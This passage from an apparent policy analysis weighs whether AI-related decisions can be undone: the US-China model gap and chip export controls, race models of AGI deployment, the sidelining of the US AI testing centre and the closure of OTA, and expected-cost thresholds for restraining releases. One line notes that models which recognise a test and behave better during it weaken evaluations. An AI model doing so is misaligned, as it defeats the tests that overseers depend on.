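Companies hold the lead for longer than those figures suggest, because the new leading model often comes from the same company as the last. The longest leads after GPT-4's were those of OpenAI's o1-mini (96 days) and o1 (98 days), which were consecutive leaders, so OpenAI was ahead for over six months. It led again from April to November 2025 with four successive models. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error.

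Companies have also regained first place quickly. By the same scores, Google overtook OpenAI in March 2025 and again that November, and each time OpenAI regained the lead about three weeks later. But OpenAI had kept working in the meantime, and it probably had its next model nearly ready. These cases show that the leading companies are close together, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a company or country could catch up after stopping for a year.

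### How far behind China is

The order between countries has been stable. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. That comparison ends in late 2025, but the gap looks similar in newer scores. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in May 2026, just under what Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier.

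In April 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek estimated the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's tests show the gap widening, while the index from Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, shows it roughly constant.

The gap looks tiny by other measures. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford's AI Index considers it "effectively closed" because the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a similar figure for the LiveBench tests in the autumn. But percentages depend heavily on the test. On Artificial Analysis's index in late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American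 one 65, a difference of 28%. Once leading models score close to the maximum on a test, a model that is many months behind can score almost as well, so the gap in months is more useful for deciding whether to slow down.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from 27 November 2026, gives the latest estimates. It starts from the lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI found for GLM-5.3 and suggests that the gap could reach nine. The higher figure is a projection that assumes Chinese developers will have less access to chips and will find distillation harder. Distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a stronger one, is one reason that following is cheaper than leading. Several Chinese labs deny relying on it.

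### Computing power and export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is now two generations behind its best chips. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and a cap on shipments at half the number sold to American customers.

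By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but no chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Beijing had advised companies to hold off buying. Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion in sales of H200s and related products in China for the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why or for how long. About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter mainland China.

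The licensing policy therefore remains in place, but it delivers no new chips. Washington has also moved to close another route to restricted chips. Lau and colleagues report that an interim rule of 16 November addresses Chinese developers' renting of them in data centres abroad. Congress is considering further measures in its annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

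These controls seem to slow Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases because it has fewer chips. But the controls have also pushed China to build its own chips. Nvidia once had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials allowed H200 sales partly because the earlier bans had encouraged Chinese companies to develop alternatives, such as Huawei's Ascend chips. By the time Washington relaxed the rule, Beijing was already steering companies towards domestic suppliers. DeepSeek is now rewriting software for Huawei's chips, which takes money and time it can't recover and makes a return to Nvidia less attractive.

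As with nuclear power and supersonic flight, changing the rule did not restore the industry's former position. A permanent ban would also prevent the administration from adjusting sales as China's own chips improve, which it has done twice in a year.

A lead in chip manufacturing is harder to overcome than a lead in AI models. Nvidia's best chips come from factories in Taiwan owned by TSMC, which depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes and is not allowed to sell to China. Engineers learn to make chips by making them, and a new factory takes years to build, so a country that fell behind could not catch up by distilling a rival's product.

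### Bombs, memory chips and machine tools

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. American intelligence had thought a Soviet test was more likely in mid-1953, but Soviet spies had obtained the American design. The American monopoly also gave the United States less power than many people expected, since it did not prevent the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948.

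American companies lost their lead in memory chips and never regained it. They dominated the market in the 1970s, but by the mid-1980s Japanese companies made most of the world's supply, and Intel left the memory business in 1985. The American and Japanese governments signed a trade agreement on chips the next year, but it did not restore the American lead in memory, and South Korea's Samsung took first place from the Japanese in the early 1990s. The United States recovered the lead in the chip industry as a whole in 1993, largely through other products, such as Intel's microprocessors.

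The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy than from inventing it. Germany led in chemicals and several other new industries in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the strongest economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of precision machinery across many American industries, helped by colleges that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. Japan led in electronics in the 1980s but did not become the top economic power, because American companies adopted computers more widely.

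Current evidence on AI use is indirect. American private investment in AI is 23 times China's, while China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Neither figure measures how many firms have changed their work because of AI.

If Ding is right, a pause on training stronger models would do a country little harm, as long as people kept adopting the existing ones. A law that discouraged hospitals or factories from using them could do much more harm, even if it did not restrict the training of stronger models. Even so, losing an industry can be permanent for the companies in it, as it was for Japan's memory makers.

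### When the lead speeds up research

AI might help its developers build better AI fast enough to stay ahead, which memory chips did not do for Intel. If a stronger model makes its developer's researchers faster, the developer gets the next model sooner, and a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up.

Amodei claimed in September 2026 that this effect was already the main reason for faster progress. Epoch AI found signs of it in the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which contributors added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the American lead may be widening for the same reason.

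Epoch AI's data from that September suggest otherwise. The best score on the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. If each model greatly accelerated work on the next, the line should bend upwards, though perhaps not immediately, because coding is only part of research and index points don't directly measure research speed. Developers have also increased their spending, so steady progress could mean that AI's help is making up for harder problems.

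AI speeds up followers' research too. The Decoder notes that Chinese developers, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, say their models speed up their own research. The leader gains ground only to the extent that its tools are better than the followers', and followers can still copy the leader.

A simple equation shows how these forces interact. Let *G* be the gap in index points. The leader has a steady advantage of *c* points a year from extra chips and money, each point of capability raises its owner's speed by *k* points a year, and the follower closes a share *m* of the gap each year by copying. Then

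$$\frac{dG}{dt}=c+(k-m)\,G$$

If copying (*m*) is stronger than self-improvement (*k*), the gap settles at *c*/(*m* − *k*). With invented values of 6 for *c*, 0.75 for *m* and zero for *k*, it settles at 8 points, or about seven months at the current pace. If *k* rises to 0.35, it settles at 15 points. The gap grows without limit only if *k* exceeds *m*.

The gap has been fairly stable since 2023, which suggests that copying has been stronger so far. A wider gap in 2027 would not by itself prove the opposite, because scarcer chips would raise *c* and better defences against distillation would lower *m*. Both changes are already under way, and either would widen the gap even if AI contributed nothing to research.

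### Deploying at an expected loss

The fear of losing permanently can do damage even if it is mistaken. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each rival *D*. Their expected payoffs are

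$$\text{Leader}=(1-S)\,\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,\qquad \text{Follower}=S\,\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

A catastrophe would harm a rival equally whether it leads or follows, so the size of the harm doesn't affect which it prefers. Suppose the prize is 100, the cost of leading is 10, the harm from a catastrophe is 200, the chance of safety is 50%, and the follower gets none of the prize. Leading is then worth 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, and following is worth −100. Each rival therefore prefers to deploy first, although it expects a net loss from doing so. Doubling the harm to 400 lowers both payoffs by 100 and doesn't change the choice.

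Leading beats following once *V* exceeds *V_P*, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only above *V_S*:

$$V_P=\frac{I}{(1-2S)\,\pi},\qquad V_S=\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\,\pi}$$

In the example these thresholds are 20 and 220. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe raises only the upper threshold, so the region grows.

The race gets worse when developers trust themselves more than their rivals. If a developer thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, leading is worth −90 even with no prize, which is better than the −100 from following. Tan counts Amodei among the developers who have reasoned this way, although by September 2026 Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down.

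Tan's result depends on two strong assumptions, one of which is that the rival will deploy if you don't. If both held back, each would get a payoff of zero, which is better than −60. Tan discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which mutual restraint is stable once the expected harm exceeds the benefit of being first. He thinks that model fits the period before a race starts and his own fits a race already under way.

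The other assumption is that the winner takes nearly everything. If the follower in the example could expect 40% of the prize, the lower threshold would rise from 20 to 100, and a prize of 100 would no longer give anyone a reason to rush. Evidence that leads are short therefore weakens the case for the suicide region, because a follower who catches up in months keeps much of the value. The Soviet Union's experience after 1945 also fits poorly with the winner-takes-all assumption. But officials who believe second place is worthless might rush even if it isn't.

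The model belongs to the literature on real options, but Tan leaves calculating the value of waiting for later work. He compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment and assumes the same chance of safety whoever goes first. This omits Bostrom's point that a leader can use part of its lead to take precautions, though Tan allows for it in his discussion of monitoring. If inspectors can confirm that the rival is far behind, the leader has time to be careful, but the danger returns when the rival gets close.

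Tan proposes changing the payoffs. A developer could post a bond that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, or rivals could agree in advance to share the winnings. In the example, the bond would have to be 400, twice the harm to each side, and the follower's share would have to be about 48%. Tan admits that nobody could post a bond twice the size of the harm from a global catastrophe, though smaller bonds would still discourage some risky launches.

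He also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because it would change only what people believe about *D*. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 are some evidence against this, although the companies paused training, whereas his prediction is about the final decision to deploy.

### The price of three, six or twelve months

If Chinese developers kept improving their models at the frontier's current rate of 14 points a year while American developers stopped, a three-month halt would cut a seven-month American lead to four months, and a six-month halt would cut it to one. After a year, the United States would be five months behind. Slowing to half speed for twice as long would have the same effect. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because followers would have less to copy as they approached a leader that had stopped.

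The equation implies that *t* years after work resumes, the difference the halt made, compared with never stopping, has been multiplied by *e* to the power (*k* − *m*)*t*. The table illustrates this with *k* − *m* equal to 0.5 and −0.5.

| Length of halt | Points lost when it ends | Still lost two years later if copying is stronger | Lost two years later if self-improvement is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
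| 3 months | 3.5 | 1.3 | 9.5 |
| 6 months | 7 | 2.6 | 19 |
| 12 months | 14 | 5.2 | 38 |

For comparison, about 19 points separate o1, from December 2024, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026. If copying has a stronger effect than self-improvement, even a year's halt is a temporary setback, and the American advantage in chips helps restore the lead. If self-improvement has the stronger effect, a three-month halt could cause a large loss, which would keep growing after the halt ended.

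If Ding is right, all three halts would do little harm as long as businesses kept adopting existing models. If Tan is right, the timing of a halt matters more than its length. A three-month halt would be safe if the rival was seven months from deploying AGI, but the halting country could lose everything if the rival was two months away. A slowdown that both countries followed and could verify, the last step of Amodei's plan, would avoid most of the loss in every case.

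Developers could measure *k* more directly than the index does by giving matched research teams either the newest model or the previous one and timing how long each takes to reach the same result. A difference of a few per cent would make a runaway lead unlikely, but if the team with the newest model finished in half the time, even a short national halt would look risky. Chinese developers would have to run the same test, since a leader gains little from tools that its followers also have.

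The chip rules of November 2026 will provide a second test. If Chinese models fall from about seven months behind to nine or ten and then stay there, scarcer chips and less copying would explain the change. If the gap keeps widening at an increasing rate after the chip supply has settled, a self-reinforcing lead would be the better explanation. One quarter's scores won't be enough to tell which is happening, because the uncertainty around a single model's score is often larger than a quarter's progress.

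## Whether lost oversight capacity can be rebuilt

A country that stops training models may lose the people who know how to build them, and a government can lose those who know how to judge them. All three positions on AI policy depend on such people, since even Rinehart's regulator, which holds authority in reserve, has to know when to use it.

Oversight capacity is hard to preserve for later use. Specialists leave for companies that pay more. Access to unreleased models also lapses, because American developers grant it voluntarily and only while they trust the officials who receive the models. Testing records stop too, and with them the ability to see how fast abilities are rising from one model to the next. A team can run the missed tests a year later, but by then it has lost the chance to warn anybody.

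### A new name, and then more access

The US Commerce Department founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, nine months later. In November 2024, a year after its founding, it published its first results from testing a model before release, in a joint report with its British counterpart.

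Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Supporters of the institute disagreed about what had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes a statement welcoming the fact that the core mission had survived under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

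There was some evidence for each side over the next year. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, including spreading American AI, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. None was about the danger of American models to the public, except perhaps "secure deployment". But the testing continued, and companies cooperated more. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May that allow tests before release, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated theirs.

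### What happened in 2026

The centre's leadership was already changing. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays a Washington Post report that he was removed because of his past job at Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official said everyone had understood the appointment to be interim, and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. The director of NIST took over as acting head.

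In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The order set up a classified process under the Treasury and two security agencies to measure models' hacking ability. The centre was expected to keep testing internally.

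Legislators from both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House that month to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In August, five Democratic senators asked for a public account of how the government decides to limit access to models. The administration later declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement that settled part of a records lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

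By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. On 12 October the broadcaster CNA carried a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. On 8 November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that officials at the centre had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

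Regular public assessment seems to have stopped, especially of American models, but some publication has continued. The joint test of Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot released in July, became public after the June instruction, and NIST has issued guidance under the centre's newest name on handling incidents during training and testing.

The centre was small throughout, receiving $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing. AP puts the British institute's budget at about eight times as much. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times, but it counts a loan that brings the American figure to about $15 million this year. Both ratios imply a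 British budget of $80–90 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff.

### Closer to power, further from the public

Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others argued that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. A White House official explained the October move by saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had kept the centre too far from decisions.

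Evidence supports the second reading. The centre apparently tested Fable 5 a few days before the government's June order led Anthropic to withdraw it, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But according to Transformer, the tests seem to have had little influence on the outcome. The centre's independence does little good if officials don't consult it.

The two White House officials who help manage the centre illustrate both readings. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the centre needed more resources. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who told it to stop publishing.

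Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help hackers choose which model to use. But influence inside an administration ends when that administration leaves office, while a published assessment stays available to Congress, outside researchers and the next government. Congress renewed the Patriot Act twice without public debate on its most important use, and legislators who can't see the centre's results are in much the same position. If the centre keeps its staff and its classified results, a later government could still recover most of the loss by publishing those results.

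### Britain's change of name

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, four months before the American change. Ministers narrowed its work to serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. This was a loss for people who worked on those subjects, but the institute kept its money and experts and continued to publish work, including its July 2026 measurements of open models.

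Developers' documents suggest how far the two offices have diverged. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American centre found. The centre may have reported some in secret, so this is stronger evidence about what the public can learn from the centre than about its skill.

Britain's AISI is also close to political power. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. So reporting to politicians does not by itself silence a testing office. But AISI has no regulatory powers either, and a minister who disliked its findings could probably do to it what the White House did to CAISI.

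### The office that Congress never reopened

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) provides a longer record than the American centre, whose troubles are months old. Congress created the OTA in 1972 to advise legislators on science and technology. It wrote about 750 reports, on subjects from missile defence to lie detectors. Panels of outside experts and interested parties reviewed each study, and a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats supervised the office. Its reports usually set out options without recommending one.

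In November 1994 Republicans won control of Congress after promising smaller government. They wanted to start with Congress itself, and they ended the roughly $22 million a year that funded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The office closed on 29 September 1995.

Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so legislators could reopen the office simply by funding it. They have tried repeatedly. In 2018 the House voted 217 to 195 against giving the office $2.5 million. A House committee approved $6 million the next year, but the final budget left the money out.

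The OTA's reports survive in online archives, but Congress lost about 140 permanent staff who knew both the subjects and the legislators, and it lost the habit of consulting them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has rebuilt part of this capacity. It tried its first technology assessment in 2002 and set up a dedicated team in 2019, which has grown from about 50 people to more than 100. After the team was set up, a review that Congress commissioned advised strengthening existing offices instead of reviving the OTA, so the partial replacement became an argument against restoring the original.

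Some of the method also survived abroad, because several European parliaments had set up similar offices and kept them. As with reactors, foreign practice could help a country that wanted to start again.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is famous because it never came back, so it is a poor guide to how often such offices return. Legislators may also not have wanted it back. An AI testing centre would be harder to restore in one respect, because it would need confidential access to companies' products, which the OTA did not.

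### Months to close, years to reopen

| Loss | Time it took | Recovery so far |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent director of the American centre | Four days for Burns, three months for Fall | None in the almost 16 weeks to 8 November 2026 |
| Regular public assessments | One instruction | Not resumed after five months |
| OTA | Under eleven months from election to closure | A smaller team at another office after about 23 years; the OTA itself never reopened |

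Hiring explains only part of the asymmetry. The American and British institutes had government support and were running useful tests about a year after they were founded. The OTA has stayed closed for 31 years mainly because there haven't been enough votes in Congress to revive it.

Let *L* be the average number of years an office works before a government closes or silences it, *W* the average wait until another government wants it back, and *R* the time to rebuild. In the long run the country has a working office for this share of the time:

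$$\frac{L}{L+W+R}$$

If *L* is 8, *W* is 4 and *R* is 2, the share is 57%. Rebuilding instantly would raise the share only to 67%, while doubling the office's average life to 16 years would raise it to 73%. Protecting an office from closure would therefore do more than learning to rebuild it quickly.

Even a short gap in AI oversight can do harm, because tests go out of date as quickly as METR's did. A team that needed two years to rebuild would return with tests for models nobody used any more.

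A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. A statute would make it harder for a president to sideline the centre, particularly if it required publication. But the OTA also had a statute, and Congress closed it by withholding money. Funding the centre several years in advance would protect against that, but would also make a badly run office harder to close. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill expires in early January unless it becomes law first.

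### Who else could do the work

Private evaluators already do some oversight work. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was more detailed than anything the American government published. But companies can limit an outside evaluator's access or stop working with it, as AP points out. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, also told AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake made along the way.

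The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with Trump in September relies on auditors. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), the companies promised at a meeting with officials in early December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether the companies are keeping to the accord. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the government may also let the industry set up its own safety standards body.

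Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed modeling such a body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. But a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises that authority and can reject its rules, so the comparison supports keeping a competent public office, as Winter and Bullock argue. The Obernolte–Trahan June draft would have given CAISI that role by having it license auditors, although developers would not have had to follow the auditors' advice.

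State agencies have legal power that the federal centre lacks. California requires developers to report serious safety incidents to its emergency services office, and New York is due to enforce similar duties from January 2027. Neither state has a team that tests frontier models or routine access to classified information. A state could hire testers, but the FRONTIER Act would stop it from adding new audit duties.

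The best current substitute is probably the UK's AISI, which already tests American models before release. Relying on it would leave American officials dependent on another government's budget and on companies' willingness to keep submitting models.

### Evidence that would settle it

Developers could give the same unreleased model to AISI, the American centre and the auditors they are now hiring, and have each test it independently. If the auditors found nearly as many serious flaws as AISI, governments could buy much of their capacity when they needed it, and losing a public office would matter less. The accord would be a poor replacement if the auditors missed most of those flaws.

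The effect of moving staff to the White House is also measurable. The centre could publish its assessments after a year's delay, with the hacking details removed, and historians or congressional investigators could compare them with what officials decided. It would support the critics if warnings became vaguer after October 2026, or the officials who wanted the centre closer if decisions began to follow the test results.

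If Congress does increase the budget, the speed of rebuilding can be judged by when the centre appoints a permanent director, when its technical staff doubles, and when a developer next publicly credits it with finding a flaw. Reaching all three within a year or so would suggest that the damage of 2026 was shallow. If the posts stayed empty despite the money, the more likely cause would be a loss of trust among specialists, which a larger budget alone would not repair.

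## How to weigh the irreversibilities against each other

Changes to rules, deployed systems, technological leads and testing offices can all be reversed to some extent, some within days and others hardly at all. A government deciding whether to hold back an AI system has to consider how far and how quickly each change can be reversed, how large the possible losses are, and how likely the system is to be dangerous.

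### The threshold for restraint

Let *p* be the chance that the system is dangerous. If the government releases a dangerous system, people lose *h* before anyone discovers the danger, and a further *H* that would be permanent if nobody repaired any of it. If the government restrains a harmless system, people lose *b* in benefits before anyone discovers the mistake, and a further *B* that would otherwise be permanent. Write *r_D* for the share of *H* that people can recover after a mistaken release, and *r_R* for the share of *B* they can recover after mistaken restraint. The two mistakes then cost

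$$C_D=h+(1-r_D)H,\qquad C_R=b+(1-r_R)B$$

In this simple version a correct decision costs nothing. Releasing has an expected cost of *p* × *C_D*, and restraining has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C_R*, so the government should restrain when

$$p>\frac{C_R}{C_R+C_D}$$

The rest of this calculation uses invented figures. Let *h* and *b* both be 10, *H* be 1,000 and *B* be 100, so the lasting harm from a dangerous system is ten times the lasting benefit of a safe one. "Easy to undo" means that people recover 90% of the lasting loss, and "hard to undo" means they recover 10%.

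| Situation | Cost of mistaken restraint | Cost of mistaken release | Restrain if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules easy to undo, releases hard | 20 | 910 | 2.2% |
| Rules hard to undo, releases easy | 100 | 110 | 47.6% |
| Both hard to undo | 100 | 910 | 9.9% |
| Both easy to undo | 20 | 110 | 15.4% |

Two officials who agree that the chance of danger is 5% will disagree about what to do if one thinks the rule could be repealed easily and the other doesn't. Much of the argument between Rinehart and the supporters of restraint could therefore continue even if they agreed about the risk.

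The threshold is higher when both mistakes are easy to undo than when both are hard to undo. The two mistakes cause equal temporary losses, but their lasting losses differ by a factor of ten. Undoing a mistake removes most of its lasting losses, so the temporary losses carry more weight. If people could recover all the lasting losses, the threshold would be 50%.

Which row applies depends on the system and the rule. Customers recovered quickly when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, but nobody would be able to withdraw the first open-weight model that could help design a pathogen. Colorado replaced its AI Act before it applied to anyone, whereas American reactor builders have yet to recover from a 35-year gap in construction. A government can therefore have good reason to hold back one system and allow the release of another, and there is no single threshold for restraining AI.

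Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, makes the same point about precaution in general. An official can estimate the harm from a mistake only after specifying the intervention, because a 90-day delay and a permanent ban go wrong in different ways. He also includes the harm that a precaution does even when it is justified. When countries phased out CFCs, for example, some of the substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals, and their higher price slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Suppose restraint does an extra 50 of harm whether or not the system is dangerous. Mistaken restraint then does 150 of harm, and the net harm of mistaken release falls to 860, because restraint would have done 50 of harm too. If both mistakes are hard to undo, the threshold rises from 9.9% to 14.9%.

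### What a better recall or a better repeal is worth

At a 5% chance of danger, with both mistakes hard to undo, the expected loss is 45.5 from releasing and 95 from restraining, so the government should release. If it could first build the capacity to find faults sooner and withdraw systems more completely, raising the recoverable share of the harm from 10% to 50%, a mistaken release would lead to a loss of 510. The expected loss from releasing would then fall to 25.5, so that capacity is worth up to 20.

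A government could instead spend the money on making restraint easier to undo, for example by adding a sunset clause or paying research teams to stay together during a pause. The table shows the most it should pay for either improvement.

| Chance of danger | Raising recovery after release to 50% | Raising recovery after restraint to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 0 |
| 5% | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | 39 | 36 |
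| 15% | 8.5 | 34 |
| 20% | 0 | 32 |

Better recall helps only a government that would release the system, and easier repeal helps only one that would restrain it. Both are worth most when the choice between release and restraint is close. If an official puts the danger at 15%, better recall changes the decision from restraint to release. At 20%, the official would restrain with or without better recall, and should fund ways to end the restraint safely. Winter and Bullock's case for building capacity first is therefore strongest for people who are unsure whether to restrain, and weaker for those who think the danger is already high.

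### When people dispute the probability

People who disagree about *p* may still agree about the decision. When both mistakes are hard to undo, an official who estimates *p* at 1% and one who estimates it at 8% should both release. A disagreement about *p* affects the decision only if the estimates fall on different sides of the 9.9% threshold.

Suppose the estimates range from 5% to 20%. If the government restrains and the right figure is 5%, its expected loss is 49.5 higher than if it had released. If it releases and the right figure is 20%, its expected loss is 102 higher than if it had restrained. Restraining is therefore safer over that range. If the estimates ranged from 1% to 12%, releasing would be safer, because wrongly releasing would add at most 21.2 to the expected loss, while wrongly restraining could add up to 89.9.

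Tests can also move the estimate. Kaivanto treats a test as a noisy score that tends to be higher for dangerous systems. The government should restrain if the score it sees is more likely to come from a dangerous system than from a harmless one by a factor of at least

$$\ell^{*}=\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C_R}{C_D}$$

At 5%, with both mistakes hard to undo, the factor is about 2.1. How much a test helps depends on the gap between the average scores of dangerous and harmless systems, measured in standard deviations. With a gap of 1, the best use of the test catches 41% of dangerous systems, wrongly stops 11% of harmless ones, and is worth about 8. With a gap of 2, it catches 74%, wrongly stops 9%, and is worth about 25. Adding the recall capacity from before brings the total to about 32, less than the sum of the two values, because a government that catches more dangerous systems has fewer to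 recall.

A very weak test rarely changes the decision. If the gap is only 0.2, the release would go ahead at almost any score when both mistakes are hard to undo, and would be stopped at almost any score when rules are easy to undo. Kaivanto expects society to split like this when the public stops trusting the science, because each group then decides by its own view of the costs. Models that recognise a test and behave better during it also narrow the gap.

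Kaivanto also thinks regulatory sandboxes suit particular applications of general-purpose models better than the models themselves. His reason is that a regulator can list the ways a medical device might fail, but the possible uses of a language model are open-ended, so nobody can estimate with much confidence how bad a mistake would be.

### Recovery that depends on rivals

The calculation so far assumes that restraint prevents the harm. Suppose there is a chance *q* that a rival releases an equally dangerous system anyway. Restraint then prevents only a share 1 − *q* of the expected harm, and the threshold becomes *C_R* / (*C_R* + (1 − *q*)*C_D*). If both mistakes are hard to undo, the threshold rises from 9.9% to 18% when *q* is 50%, and to 52% when *q* is 90%. An agreement that reduced *q* from 90% to 20% would lower it to about 12%. Restraint may therefore be justified under a treaty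 but not under a national rule that restricts the same system in the same way.

Rivals also affect who gains from restraint. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey 2026) points out that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. A hostile state might steal the weights or use a foreign model, while a hospital's small security team waits. In the paper's illustrative figures, well-resourced attackers find a substitute after an average of about 1.05 years and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years. Immediate release raises the chance that attackers have the capability a year later by 39 percentage points, and the chance that defenders have it by 50 points. For amateur criminals, who had almost no chance of finding a substitute, the increase is nearly 100 points.

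Commey also works out when it helps to give defenders a head start. If they take an average of 1/μ years to put their protection in place and attackers take 1/λ years to find a substitute, the chance that defenders finish first within a window of τ years is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

With his baseline figures, defenders need about five months, and a one-year window succeeds 70% of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers need three months, a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time, and an unlimited window would do no better. A year's delay can therefore provide almost no protection, even if it looks like a precaution.

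He compared permanent control, a defenders' window, release with safeguards and release without them under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards came out best in 44% of them and permanent control in 18%. Permanent control's share fell to 8% when he narrowed the ranges of his assumptions and rose to 32% when he widened them. The shares reflect the ranges he chose and don't measure how likely each policy is to be right.

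Commey counts lasting losses under control as well as under release, since a single hosted provider could fail, be broken into or come under political control. An analyst who treats publication as the only irreversible step would leave out the losses under control. When Commey assumed larger losses of this kind, permanent control's share fell from about 26% to 13%. Assuming that attackers find substitutes faster had almost the same effect.

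### Options that expire

A government's mistakes get harder to undo while it waits for evidence, because users build on deployed systems and researchers leave restricted fields. Tewari notes that a firm that only waits keeps its flexibility but builds no ability of its own, and the same is true of a regulator.

Suppose people can recover 90% of either loss if they learn the truth immediately. For each year of delay, the recoverable share falls by 20 percentage points after a release and by 10 points under restraint, to a minimum of 10% in both cases.

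| Years until people learn the truth | Recoverable after release | Recoverable after restraint | Restrain if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 15.4% |
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% | 6.2% |
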